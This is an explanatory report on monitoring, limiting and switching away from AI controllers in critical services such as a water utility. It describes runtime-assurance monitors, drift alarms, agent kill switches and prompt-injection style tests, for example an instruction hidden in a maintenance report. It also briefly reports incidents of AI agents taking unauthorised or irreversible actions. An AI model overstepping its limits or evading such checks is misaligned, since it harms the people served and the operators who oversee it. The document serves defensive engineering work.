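Two problems remain largely unsolved. The first is limiting the combined effect of many calls that are each permitted, which Surapani and colleagues found existing systems do poorly. The utility's rule about 6 sites is a crude limit on one kind of action, and it exists only because someone anticipated the need for it. The second problem is who writes the rules. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that the user who gives an agent its task may know nothing about security. An essential service at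 least has engineers who can write rules for a short list of tasks, which is a good reason to give an agent a narrow job.

### Bounds and rate limits in the controller

The dosing AI sends its requested dose to a conventional controller at each site, which applies two limits. The dose can't exceed 3.0 milligrams per litre, and it can't rise by more than 0.2 milligrams per litre in 10 minutes. All the figures are invented. If the dose is 1.5 when the AI starts asking for far too much, the time to reach the ceiling is:

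(3.0 − 1.5) / 0.2 × 10 minutes = 75 minutes

An operator needs 45 minutes to take over one site, so staff who notice the rise within half an hour can stop it before it reaches the ceiling.

If the incoming water contains no chlorine, the residual can't exceed the dose, so a dose ceiling of 3.0 keeps it below the utility's maximum of 4.0, provided the flow meter is accurate. The controller uses the meter's reading to calculate how much chlorine to add. If the meter reads a third too high, the real dose at the ceiling is 4.0, which leaves no safety margin.

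A ceiling on the dose doesn't prevent underdosing, and applying the same rate limit to reductions helps very little. Suppose the dose is 1.5, the water uses up 1.2, and the residual is 0.3. A cut of only 0.1 would bring the residual down to the minimum of 0.2, and the rate limit would let the AI make that cut in 5 minutes.

A fixed minimum dose isn't enough either. A minimum of 1.4 would keep the residual at 0.2 on that day. After a storm, the same river water might use up 2.0, and a dose of 1.4 would then leave no chlorine. The minimum therefore has to depend on the residual, measured by a sensor that doesn't rely on the AI supplier's software.

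Enforcing a floor also takes more than rejecting requests. When a controller rejects a dose that is too high, it can apply 3.0 instead, and the water stays within tolerance for a while. But if the residual is falling because the river has changed, rejecting the AI's latest request doesn't produce a high enough dose. A second controller has to calculate a better dose and apply it.

### Independent safety shutdown

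Many industrial plants have a safety shutdown system with its own sensor, logic and switch, separate from the equipment that normally runs the process. It does one simple thing, such as stopping a pump when a reading passes a fixed value. CISA says large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, so this system should not contain one, and the AI should have no access to it.

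At the water utility, the chlorine pump could be stopped if the residual reaches 3.8 milligrams per litre. If the dose limits work, the residual should never get that high, so a shutdown would mean something else had failed, perhaps the flow meter.

Stopping the pump prevents an overdose but leaves the water underdosed. The shutdown system must therefore also either close the outlet, so that customers draw on the water already in the tanks, or start a backup pump at a fixed dose. Many services have the same difficulty because they rely on equipment, such as hospital ventilators, that can't be switched off as safely as an industrial saw.

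Separate devices may still share a fault. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry is a software fault present in every identical copy. Engineers guard against this by using different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly recommends different algorithms or types of sensor, because duplication leaves shared design faults in place. The utility gains little if its shutdown system uses the same make of chlorine sensor, with the same software, as the main controller.

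### Simplex and runtime assurance

An operator would usually rather continue the service with a simpler controller than shut it down. The Simplex architecture allows this by using a decision module to switch between a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe and a simple one that engineers have verified. Such arrangements are called runtime assurance. Engineers have applied them to aircraft flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU*. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to restrict what the learned controller may do without verifying the controller itself.

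The decision module must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system. A driver who brakes at the edge of a cliff is too late, even though the car is still on the road. Engineers therefore define a recoverable region R, the set of all states from which the simple controller could take over and keep the system safe from then on.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, give the switching condition. Let x be the present state, u the action that the AI proposes and η the time until the next decision. The module must switch to the simple controller if either of these is true:

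- Action u could take the system from x into an unsafe state at some moment within the time η.
- Action u could leave the system outside R at the end of that time.

If the system starts inside R, it stays safe however badly the AI behaves. Whenever the module lets the AI act, the system is still in R at the next decision. If the AI's next action fails the check, the simple controller takes over from a state in which it can recover.

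Calculating every state that the system could reach is often too slow, so Damare and colleagues use a shortcut. They construct a function h(x), called a barrier certificate, that is positive only inside R. The module predicts its value after the next step, ĥ(x, u), and subtracts the largest possible error in that prediction, λ(u). It switches if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

It also switches if the system is so close to the edge of its normal operating range that the error estimate might not hold.

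They tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the solar panels' voltage, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The simple controller was a type that power engineers already use. In the simplest configuration, the neural network was faster, bringing the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the simple controller.

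To test the switch, the researchers replaced the neural network with a program that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched after an average of 127.4 steps, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have passed the limit at an average of 130.2 steps. They also searched 100,000 starting states in each of three configurations for inputs that would make the neural network err, and found 19 in total. All 19 caused a violation when the network ran alone, but none did with the switch in place.

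These are good results, but the proof depends on a mathematical model of the grid, and the simulation closely matched that model. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen on real equipment. The researchers built a Simplex controller for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path, and deliberately reversed its steering to imitate a fault. In a simulation that matched their model, predicting one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of its path in all 4,000 runs.

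The physical robot strayed by as much as 11.4 metres with the same one-step prediction, which used a model that left out effects such as wheel slip. When the module predicted 10 steps ahead, the simple controllers took over 129 times, and the robot still broke the limit 3 times. At 15 steps, it stayed within 0.69 metres through all 70 takeovers. Seventy takeovers without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%, even if each one counts as an independent trial. Predicting further ahead also makes the module interrupt the main controller earlier, which is a drawback.

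The monitor that switches control away from the AI needs protection from the AI. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, run the neural network and the safety functions in two isolated parts of one computer, so the monitor can still switch controllers if the network crashes, responds late or comes under attack. They warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable, and that engineers must measure the delay between the two parts.

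Alternatives to switching include a safety filter, which changes the AI's action as little as necessary, and a blending design, which gradually mixes the two controllers' outputs. Jäger and colleagues point out that a filter may need heavy calculation at every step and can flicker on and off near the boundary, and that a blend is difficult to prove safe.

### A Simplex switch for the water utility

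The utility's simple controller could raise the dose steadily whenever the residual is too low, but it must take over from the AI early enough to allow for the delay in measurement. Suppose, with invented figures, that the water takes 5 minutes to reach the sensor, so the controller responds to a change in the dose 5 minutes late. In that time the AI can cut the dose by 0.1 milligrams per litre and a change in the river can use up another 0.05, so the residual may already be 0.15 lower than the sensor shows. To keep the residual above 0.2, the simple controller must take over when the reading falls to 0.35.

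But the AI aims for a residual of 0.3, so it would never be in control. The utility could fix this by limiting reductions much more strictly than increases. If the AI could lower the dose by no more than 0.02 every 10 minutes, the hidden drop would be at most 0.06, and the simple controller could wait until the reading fell to 0.26 before taking over.

The simple controller can recover from there because it is allowed to raise the dose by 0.1 milligrams per litre in 5 minutes, twice as fast as the river's chlorine demand rises. But the dose has a ceiling, so a Simplex switch can't protect the water once demand exceeds 2.8 milligrams per litre.

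The switch responds to the state of the water and works without information about the AI's accuracy. Monitoring that accuracy is a separate way to detect trouble.

### Approval by a hurried operator

Critics of approval rules argue that a tired operator will simply click "yes". Thapa and colleagues describe a gap between nominal control, in which a person has the authority to intervene, and effective control, in which the person is able to do so. Operators may trust the AI too readily, and it may act faster than anyone can review its actions. CISA adds that false alarms distract operators and lead to further errors.

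Arithmetic supports the critics. If the utility required approval for all 3,840 doses a day, a request would arrive every 22.5 seconds. Six operators working around the clock would each have 2 minutes and 15 seconds per request, with no time for anything else. If only 1% of doses needed approval, the whole team would get about 38 requests a day, or one every 38 minutes. Approval can therefore work only if bounds cover nearly all the other doses.

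CISA advises operators to limit active AI control of equipment without a human in the loop. It suggests using safety thresholds or readings from a different sensor to decide when a person must step in. The utility's arrangement fits this advice because a person decides on high doses and widespread cuts but not on routine adjustments.

The request should show the independent sensor's reading and the dose from the utility's own table, so that the operator can compare the AI's proposal with them. If nobody answers, nothing should change.

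The utility can also measure how well its operators check requests by mixing in deliberately wrong ones, which are blocked from reaching the pumps. If operators approve 10 out of 50 wrong requests, the approval step stops about 80% of errors. That is useful but not enough on its own, so the controller still blocks any dose above 3.5, no matter who approved it.

### When a fixed limit blocks the right action

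An emergency may require an action beyond a limit that an engineer set in advance. Suppose a flood washes so much organic matter into the river that the water uses up 2.9 milligrams of chlorine per litre. A dose limit of 3.0 milligrams per litre, set to protect customers from too much chlorine, would then leave a residual of only 0.1, too little to protect them from germs.

The rate limit causes a smaller delay of the same kind. If a storm suddenly raises the water's chlorine demand by 0.8, the dose takes 40 minutes to catch up. The utility can accept this because its tolerance allows 4 hours.

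The approval class lets an operator allow a dose of up to 3.5, which is enough for this flood. This is better than removing the ceiling, because an AI is least reliable in conditions that were rare in its data. The higher ceiling does leave less margin for other faults, since a flow meter that reads one-seventh too high would now be enough to bring the real dose to 4.0. The permission should therefore expire after a few hours unless somebody renews it.

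The utility could also vary the limit with conditions. Jäger and colleagues found that only a small region was safe for every possible curve in the robot's path, but that the robot could safely use a larger region when it knew which curve was coming. Similarly, the utility could allow higher doses when the river contains more organic matter. The limit would then depend on another sensor, and anyone who could falsify that sensor's readings could raise the limit.

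In a worse flood, even a dose of 3.5 may be too little. The AI and its controller can't solve that, so staff must decide whether to dose by hand beyond the normal limits or stop the supply. The objection is therefore partly right, because any fixed limit will sometimes block a correct action. The utility should set limits that leave staff time to act before the block causes unacceptable harm.

### Testing that each limit holds

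A limit is much easier to test than the AI because testers don't need the AI to do it. They can send the controller the worst commands they can think of. The utility could run the following tests, most of them on the bench where it has already connected a real controller to simulated water.

| Limit | What the testers do | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| One-way export | Send traffic from the AI's side to every address on the control network | Nothing arrives |
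| Credentials | Log in as the AI and attempt every forbidden action, including raising the ceiling | Every attempt fails and appears in the log |
| Ceiling | Request 3.0, 3.1 and 30, then a negative number, text and an out-of-date command | The controller accepts only the 3.0 |
| Rate limit | Request two increases seconds apart, then restart the controller during a rise | The dose never rises faster than 0.02 a minute |
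| Safety shutdown | Give its sensor a high reading while the main controller is off | The pump stops and the outlet closes or the backup starts |
| Simplex switch | Replace the AI with a program that always cuts the dose | The residual stays above 0.2 |
| Approval | Mix in deliberately wrong requests | Operators reject the share that the utility set beforehand |

The rate limit shows why testers should look for loopholes. If a programmer wrote it as "no more than 0.2 in each 10-minute period", the AI could raise the dose by 0.2 at the end of one period and again at the start of the next. The dose would then rise from 1.5 to the ceiling in 60 minutes instead of 75. A controller that changes the dose continuously, by at most 0.02 a minute, doesn't have this fault.

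For agents, the testers should also try indirect routes and combinations of actions. They could hide an instruction in a maintenance report, ask one agent to pass a forbidden task to another, or request small cuts at 7 sites within an hour. To pass, the enforcement point has to block the call when the language model makes it. A refusal by the model doesn't count, since the model might answer differently next time.

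After the bench tests, the utility should test the Simplex switch and the safety shutdown again at a real site, with the outlet closed so that no test water reaches customers. The delivery robot using one-step prediction passed every run of the simulation that matched its model, but the physical robot strayed 11 metres from its path. Delays, worn valves and slow sensors could similarly mean that a takeover at 0.26 comes too late.

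A limit that passed its test last year may no longer be in force. A technician may restore a controller from an old backup, or staff may raise a limit during a flood and forget to lower it. The utility should compare every site's settings with the approved list each day, using an account that the AI can't reach. It should also repeat the relevant tests whenever somebody changes a controller, a network rule or a permission.

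## Detecting failure and switching to the fallback

Enforced limits keep the AI's worst doses from reaching the pumps, but they don't alert the water utility when the AI begins to fail. If the AI's answers get worse but still arrive on time and without error messages, the utility needs its own alarm. The utility must then finish switching to the fallback within the 4 hours its impact tolerance allows. CISA tells operators to set thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI control, but leaves them to choose the numbers.

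### Checks on timing and inputs

An outage is the easiest failure to detect. The dosing AI sends each site a request every 15 minutes, so the site's controller can restart a timer when each one arrives and stop relying on the AI if the timer reaches 20 minutes. Each request should also include the time of the sensor readings it is based on, because a frozen program could keep sending yesterday's dose on schedule and the timer would never run out.

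Before the controller accepts the dose, software can also check every input against the conditions the utility approved the AI for. This would detect water below 4°C, a missing reading or two chlorine sensors that disagree.

A more ambitious version of this check is an out-of-distribution detector, which uses numbers from inside the AI model to score how much each new input differs from the training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested six such detectors on aerial photographs. The model's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on a different collection of photographs, so there was a real problem to detect. At the setting that flagged 95% of the unfamiliar photographs, the detectors also flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones, which is too many false alarms for any operator to use as a trigger. These were public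 test images, and a detector may do better on a few readings from a river, but the utility would have to show that with its own records.

### How well drift detectors work

A drift detector compares a batch of recent inputs with an older reference batch. Almansour and Tonguz found that comparing batches usually worked better than scoring photographs one at a time. One method consistently detected the change from batches of only 16, while others needed more. However, a water site that takes one reading every 15 minutes needs 4 hours to collect 16, which is the longest the utility can tolerate. Pooling readings from all 40 sites would be faster but could hide a change at one of them.

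The study measured how often these batch tests flagged changed data, but not how often they flagged data that hadn't changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by simulating 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 inputs. One common measure, the population stability index, divides the reference data into ten equal groups and compares the share of new records in each group (pᵢ) with the share of reference records (qᵢ):

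PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The usual alarm threshold for the index is 0.2. Although nothing had changed, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch held 50 records, on 29 days when it held 100, and on an average of 1.6 days when it held 200. A batch of 50 puts only about five records in each group, so chance alone can shift the shares a long way. One water site produces 96 readings a day, close to the 100-record batch size.

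The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did much better. It averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size, and after a large change it raised an alarm on up to 90% of days. A third test, maximum mean discrepancy, raised just as few false alarms but detected almost none of the changes. Singh also reports that a stricter statistical threshold greatly reduces false alarms, but the paper's detailed results show identical counts with and without it, so an operator shouldn't rely on that advice.

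Results on real hospital records are mixed. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate deploying a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Their monitor used the model's predictions, so it could detect shifts before patients' outcomes were known. It detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, which lowered the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease by 0.12. The monitor also detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, but found none when the researchers looked at the pandemic period as a whole, which suggests that comparing data over a long period can hide a brief shift.

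The Toronto monitor used maximum mean discrepancy, the test that had detected almost nothing in Singh's simulation. A test's record on one kind of data is therefore a poor guide to its value on another, so the utility should run data from its own past floods and sensor faults through a detector before relying on it. Few others have published results from routine use, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study for hospitals, mentions only a small number of monitoring systems in operation.

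### Checks on the answers

Monitoring only the AI's inputs can cause false alarms and can miss a decline in its answers. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that indirect monitoring may miss drift that matters to patients. The utility therefore needs to check the doses too.

A water utility can check for failures by giving the AI test cases for which chemists have already agreed the right dose, while software stops its answers from reaching the pumps. Suppose the utility runs 20 varied cases every night. If a faulty update makes the AI wrong on 10% of such cases, the chance that at least one test reveals it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the update makes it wrong on only 1%, the chance is about 18%. These tests are good at detecting when the supplier has changed the model without notice, but they can't detect a change in the river.

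The utility can also compare each dose with one from its own dosing table. The two will often differ a little, or there would be no reason to buy the AI, so a single gap proves nothing. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small gaps that persist:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k)

Here dₜ is how far the AI's latest dose falls below the table's, k is the gap the utility considers normal, and an alarm sounds when the total S passes a limit. Suppose k is 0.05 milligrams per litre, the limit is 0.3, and the AI starts dosing 0.12 too low, enough to lower the residual from 0.3 to 0.18. The total grows by 0.07 with each dose and passes the limit on the fifth, an hour after the first. An alarm that sounded only when a single gap reached 0.3 would miss this error, because each gap is only 0.12.

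If the river changes, the table may also be wrong, but the independent chlorine sensor will still show a low residual within about 5 minutes.

Real outcomes give the most convincing evidence, but they arrive late. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the 2016 to 2020 scores of a tool that estimates which American veterans will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Among the veterans it rated as high-risk, the share who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false positives in the final year. The share fell partly because these outcomes became rarer overall.

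The researchers found large shifts in 19 of the tool's inputs or strong predictors. When they rebuilt the tool without the inputs they had linked to the drift, its performance declined just as much. So a drift alarm can identify changed inputs without showing how to repair the model.

At the water utility, laboratory tests for germs take about a day. They come too late to trigger a switch within 4 hours, but they can show whether the faster checks have been missing something.

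### Setting a trigger

A trigger needs a threshold, a duration, a person or system with the authority to switch, and a deadline for switching. The utility might choose the following (the figures are invented).

| What the utility watches | Threshold | Duration | Who or what may switch | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's requests | None for 20 minutes | No further wait | Site controller | 1 minute |
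| Approved conditions | Any input outside them | 2 readings in a row | Site controller | 1 minute |
| Independent chlorine sensor | Residual below 0.26 milligrams per litre | No further wait | Site controller | 1 minute |
| Gap between the AI and the dosing table | CUSUM total above 0.3 | No further wait | Operator, or the controller if nobody answers | 15 minutes |
| Known-answer cases | Any wrong dose | Same result on a repeat | Duty engineer | 1 hour |
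| Drift in inputs | Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm | 2 weeks in a row | Duty engineer, after investigating | 1 week |

The utility can choose the thresholds by counting from its shadow-running records how often each would have raised an alarm on an ordinary day.

If nobody answers an alarm about the dosing table, the site switches to its fallback. OpenAI has a similar rule for its most severe monitoring alerts. According to Gulf News, the company says it should pause the activity unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This protects a service when nobody responds, but it also means that somebody has to investigate every false alarm quickly.

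The utility should name the person responsible for each alarm on every shift. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, describes the lack of a clear owner for AI monitoring in hospitals.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the utility combines its checks into one monitor that judges each site once an hour. One site-hour in 1,000 is bad, the monitor catches 95% of the bad hours, and it wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. These invented figures describe a better detector than most of those above. For the 40 sites:

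- Site-hours per day: 40 × 24 = 960, of which about 0.96 are bad
- Real alarms per day: 0.96 × 0.95 = about 0.9
- False alarms per day: 959 × 0.02 = about 19
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.9 / (0.9 + 19.2) = about 4.5%

Staff would get about 20 alarms a day, of which roughly one would be real. After a few weeks, they might reasonably start to assume that the next one is false. A monitor can be "95% accurate" at finding bad hours and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds. CISA asks operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives, which exposes this problem.

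As the AI improves, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false. If only one site-hour in 10,000 were bad, the monitor would still raise about 19 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real.

### What it costs to remove false alarms

The utility could wait for two hourly alarms in a row, or require a second signal to agree. The table shows the results for a fault that lasts several hours, if the second signal catches 90% of bad hours and wrongly flags 5% of good ones.

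| Rule | False alarms per day | Chance of catching the fault at the first opportunity | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 19 | 95% | None |
| Two in a row, if false alarms are independent | 0.4 | 90% | 60 minutes |
| Two in a row, if half of false alarms persist | 9.6 | 90% | 60 minutes |
| One alarm plus a second, independent signal | 1 | 86% | 5 minutes |

Confirming an alarm by repeating the check works well only against random errors. A dirty sensor will probably still be dirty an hour later, so the monitor will repeat the same false alarm. A second signal from different equipment can avoid this, but requiring both signals also increases the chance of missing a real fault.

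Waiting for repeated alarms before acting can use up the time available to switch to the fallback. In the worst case, a fault starts just after an hourly check, so 60 minutes pass before the first alarm. Waiting for a second alarm to confirm the fault takes another 60 minutes, the decision 15, the drive to the site 45 and setting the dose by hand 45. The total is 225 minutes, and only 240 are available. Waiting for a third alarm would raise it to 285. The total would also reach 285 if one of the first two checks missed the fault, which would happen in about one fault in ten.

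Other industries can wait longer. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of supply-chain forecasting, a detector that monitored forecast errors caught 92% of drift but needed 12 days to distinguish it from normal variation. Requiring several detectors to agree kept unnecessary retraining to about once a month. A retailer may accept these delays and false alarms, since a false alarm wastes some computing time and a late one leaves some stock in the wrong place.

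A graded response suits the water utility better. At the first alarm, the site's simple controller takes over while the monitor checks for a second alarm. If one follows, an operator drives to the site. Each false alarm would then cause an hour of cruder dosing, affecting about 2% of site-hours in total. Switching to the simple controller won't help if it relies on the same faulty sensor.

Operators can take similar steps with software agents. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a quarantine that suspends one queue of transactions without crashing the agent, and "circuit breakers" that stop the agent automatically when it exceeds a set limit, such as a spending cap.

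### Making the switch

Once a site has switched to the fallback, its controller must reject the AI's requests. Otherwise a request delayed by the network could arrive ten minutes later and replace the operator's dose. Each request should expire after 15 minutes, and the controller should discard any still waiting.

The switch to the fallback may interrupt the AI partway through a task. If it was lowering the dose at six connected sites and had changed only three, freezing everything would leave the network in a state that nobody had planned. The operators need a record of which changes the AI requested and which the controllers carried out, so they can decide whether to complete the plan or reverse it.

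They also need each site's current dose, flow and residual, the reason for the alarm, and how long the dosing may have been wrong. The duration lets them judge whether the tanks will dilute the badly treated water. All this information should come from the controllers and sensors, because an AI-written summary may contain the same error that caused the switch.

The starting dose also matters. If the AI has cut the dose to 1.0 milligram per litre when the water needs 1.5, a simple controller that starts from 1.0 and adds 0.1 every 5 minutes will take 25 minutes to correct it. Starting from the dosing table would usually be faster, if the table suits the current water.

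### Why stopping an agent may not stop its work

Agents can leave behind much bigger problems than a delayed dose. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace, says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may mean restricting network access and cutting the agent's link to the infrastructure that runs its model, as well as stopping the agent's process.

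An agent program repeatedly sends a description of its situation to a model, receives the next step and carries it out with other software. Ending the program on one machine may leave copies running elsewhere. Cutting the link to the model prevents all of them from getting new steps, and cutting the network prevents them from sending new commands. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) makes a similar point about the most powerful systems, which cannot be shut down by unplugging one computer because they run across many.

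None of these measures cancels a command that another system has already accepted. In an example from Gulf News, stopping an agent that has sent a payment instruction may not cancel the payment, so staff have to find out whether it is pending, complete or still possible to stop. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes a real case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it.

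When staff at the invented utility stop an agent at midnight, its maintenance ticket may already have become a work order, and a contractor will still close a valve in the morning. The stop procedure therefore has to include phoning the contractor and searching for every open ticket, work order and scheduled job that the agent's account created. Following the NCSC's advice to keep protected logs of agents' actions, available in near real time, would make that search much quicker.

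Cutting the network could also remove the staff's view of all 40 sites just when they need it, if they use the same connection as the AI. The utility should give the AI a separate connection and check that staff can still read every sensor with the AI disconnected.

### Returning to the AI

Going back too early can restart the original problem, and the pressure to go back will grow as tired staff cover more shifts. The utility should therefore write the conditions for return in advance:

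- Engineers have found the cause and tested the correction on records of the failure.
- Staff have completed, reversed or cancelled everything the AI left unfinished.
- The AI has passed its known-answer cases and run in shadow for 24 hours in conditions like those in which it failed.
- The residual has stayed above 0.28 milligrams per litre for 6 hours.
- A named manager, who doesn't work for the supplier, has approved the return.

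The site returns to the AI at a higher residual than the 0.26 at which it switches away. If the two thresholds were the same, a small fluctuation could switch the site back and forth between controllers.

Retraining the AI on recent data doesn't satisfy these conditions by itself. Subasri and colleagues found that retraining improved the Toronto hospitals' model during the pandemic. But in *DriftGuard*'s most severe cases, forecast error rose to about 22%, and retraining reduced it only to about 10%, still well above normal. Recent data are less useful when the process that produces them has changed a lot.

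The utility should take one site off the fallback first, on a weekday morning when the most staff are available. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to start agents in office hours and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. If the cause was a fault in the model, the other 39 sites should stay on the fallback until the first site has run through the conditions that caused the failure.

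## Building a fallback that can carry the load

The water utility's controllers can stop using the AI within a minute, but something else must then choose the doses at up to 40 sites, perhaps for weeks. The utility has to choose and equip that fallback before the AI goes live, because several options take months to prepare.

### What can take the AI's place

An earlier version of the AI is often the easiest fallback to arrange, since staff know it and the utility already has test results for it. It suits faults that arrive with an update, and cases where a supplier withdraws its newest model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a similar arrangement itself. When a safety filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But an older model usually runs on the same supplier's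 computers, and it may share the new one's weaknesses, such as too few winter floods in its data. After an attack that corrupts an AI's data, the most recent backup may be corrupt too, as one analyst warns in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*

A second supplier protects the operator if the first fails altogether. Another analyst told ITPro that organisations relying heavily on AI should be able to switch between several models, but that, as far as he knew, login details and conversation state can't move between them. An agent halfway through a task would probably have to start again. The water utility would also have to test the second model at its own sites. This option works best for drafting and advice, where a slightly different answer does little harm.

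Fixed rules suit tasks where engineers can write adequate ones. The utility's simple controllers and dosing tables need no outside connection and can take over at every site at once. They dose more crudely than the AI and work worst in unusual water that the engineers did not anticipate. An operator can handle such water better because she can take a sample, look at the river and phone a chemist. Manual operation suits services with few sites or slow processes.

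An operator can also reduce the service to a level the fallback can handle. If customers used 20% less water, tanks that normally last 4 hours would last 5. The utility can't expect households to respond that quickly, but it could arrange in advance for a few large factories to stop drawing water when asked.

The last option is a safe stop, which suits work that can wait. If the agents that prepare Duke Energy's interconnection studies stopped for a day, the studies would be a day late.

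The table shows how four of these options would cope with different events at the utility, assuming the AI models run on their suppliers' computers.

| Fallback | Supplier withdraws its newest model | Supplier's computers fail | Site loses its outside connection | Chlorine sensor reads wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model from the same supplier | Works | Probably fails | Fails | Fails |
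| Model from a second supplier | Works | Works, unless the suppliers share equipment | Fails | Fails |
| Fixed rules in the site's controller | Works | Works | Works | Fails if the rules use that sensor |
| Operator with a hand-held test kit | Works | Works | Works | Works |

Reduced service and a safe stop would give staff more time in all four cases, but neither produces a correct dose.

The manual method works in every event in the table, but it is the slowest to start and the hardest to provide at 40 sites. The utility therefore needs to combine methods. Fixed rules can run the sites for the first minutes or hours, operators can take over where the rules are inadequate, and another model can help if the AI will be unavailable for weeks.

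### Services that cannot stop

Stopping the service is not an acceptable fallback when people's safety depends on it. An emergency call centre, for example, has to keep answering calls when the AI that sorts them fails.

Some services can turn away new work while they finish what they have begun. Air traffic managers can delay departures, but they can't postpone a flight already in the air. When a British flight-planning system failed in August 2023, staff used their limited capacity mainly to update airborne flights and let those on the ground wait. A hospital can send new ambulances elsewhere while it treats the patients it has. The water utility can't turn away work in this way because its customers are already connected, so it can stop treating water only for as long as its tanks last.

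### One event that causes two failures

Customers lose the service if the AI fails and the fallback then fails too:

P(service lost) = P(AI fails) × P(fallback fails, given that the AI has failed)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI has a 1% chance of failing in any month and the fallback fails 5% of the times staff need it. The chance of losing the service is then 0.05% a month, which averages about one loss every 170 years.

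However, the utility may have measured that 5% in calm weather. A storm that makes the AI fail can also flood the roads, cut the power and keep operators busy with burst mains. If this raises the 5% to 50%, the chance of losing the service rises tenfold to 0.5% a month, or about once in 17 years, even though the AI fails no more often than before. A single event that disables both the AI and its fallback is called a common-cause failure.

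If a fifth of AI failures happen in storms, the fallback fails on average in 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14% of cases, and the monthly chance of losing the service is 0.14%. Storms contribute 10 of those 14 percentage points. If the supplier eliminated every AI failure in calm weather, the monthly chance would fall only to 0.10%. If the utility instead improved its fallback so that it failed in 10% of storms, the chance would fall to 0.06%. Spending on the fallback's performance in bad weather may therefore do more good than spending on a better AI.

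The utility will rarely have enough failures on record to calculate the second term. It can instead list everything the AI and the fallback each need, including power, networks, sensors, software, roads and people, and look for anything on both lists.

### The British air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023 the British air traffic company NATS lost its flight-planning system and the backup within about 20 seconds. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how it happened. The software was conventional, but an AI system with an identical copy as its backup could fail in the same way.

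The software reads each flight plan, finds the part of the route in British airspace and sends it to the controllers. At 8:32 a.m. it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It searched for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace and selected a place with the code DVL. On that part of the route DVL meant Deauville in France, but in the airline's original plan it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. To the software, the aircraft therefore appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it. The software treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, so that no false information could reach a controller. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too.

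The two systems had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in different rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and its supplier said that the backup was mainly for hardware faults, and that nobody could reasonably have found the problem in advance because the system had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering it. That record was good evidence that any given plan was unlikely to cause a failure, but it was no evidence that the backup could handle a plan that had just stopped the main system.

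NATS uses different software for the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but considered this too expensive for flight plans. In June 2024 it discovered that the original 2018 version of its flight-plan software contained a check that would have passed the troublesome plan to staff and carried on with the rest. The supplier left that check out when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS had never known it was there. An old version on standby would have kept working that morning, though it might have had other problems, because the rewrite was meant to suit a redesign of the airspace.

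Once both systems had stopped, staff had to type in flight plans by hand. They could enter about 60 an hour, while the software handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. NATS had seven terminals at its Swanwick centre, enough for the few plans that the software normally rejected. Its other centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but staff there were not trained to enter complete plans.

Controllers also had four hours of stored flight data, but airlines kept changing their plans, and NATS estimated that staff could keep the data accurate by hand for only about two hours. A water utility's reserve would deteriorate in a similar way if the water lost chlorine while standing in the tanks. An operator should therefore work out how long its reserve stays usable as well as how long it lasts.

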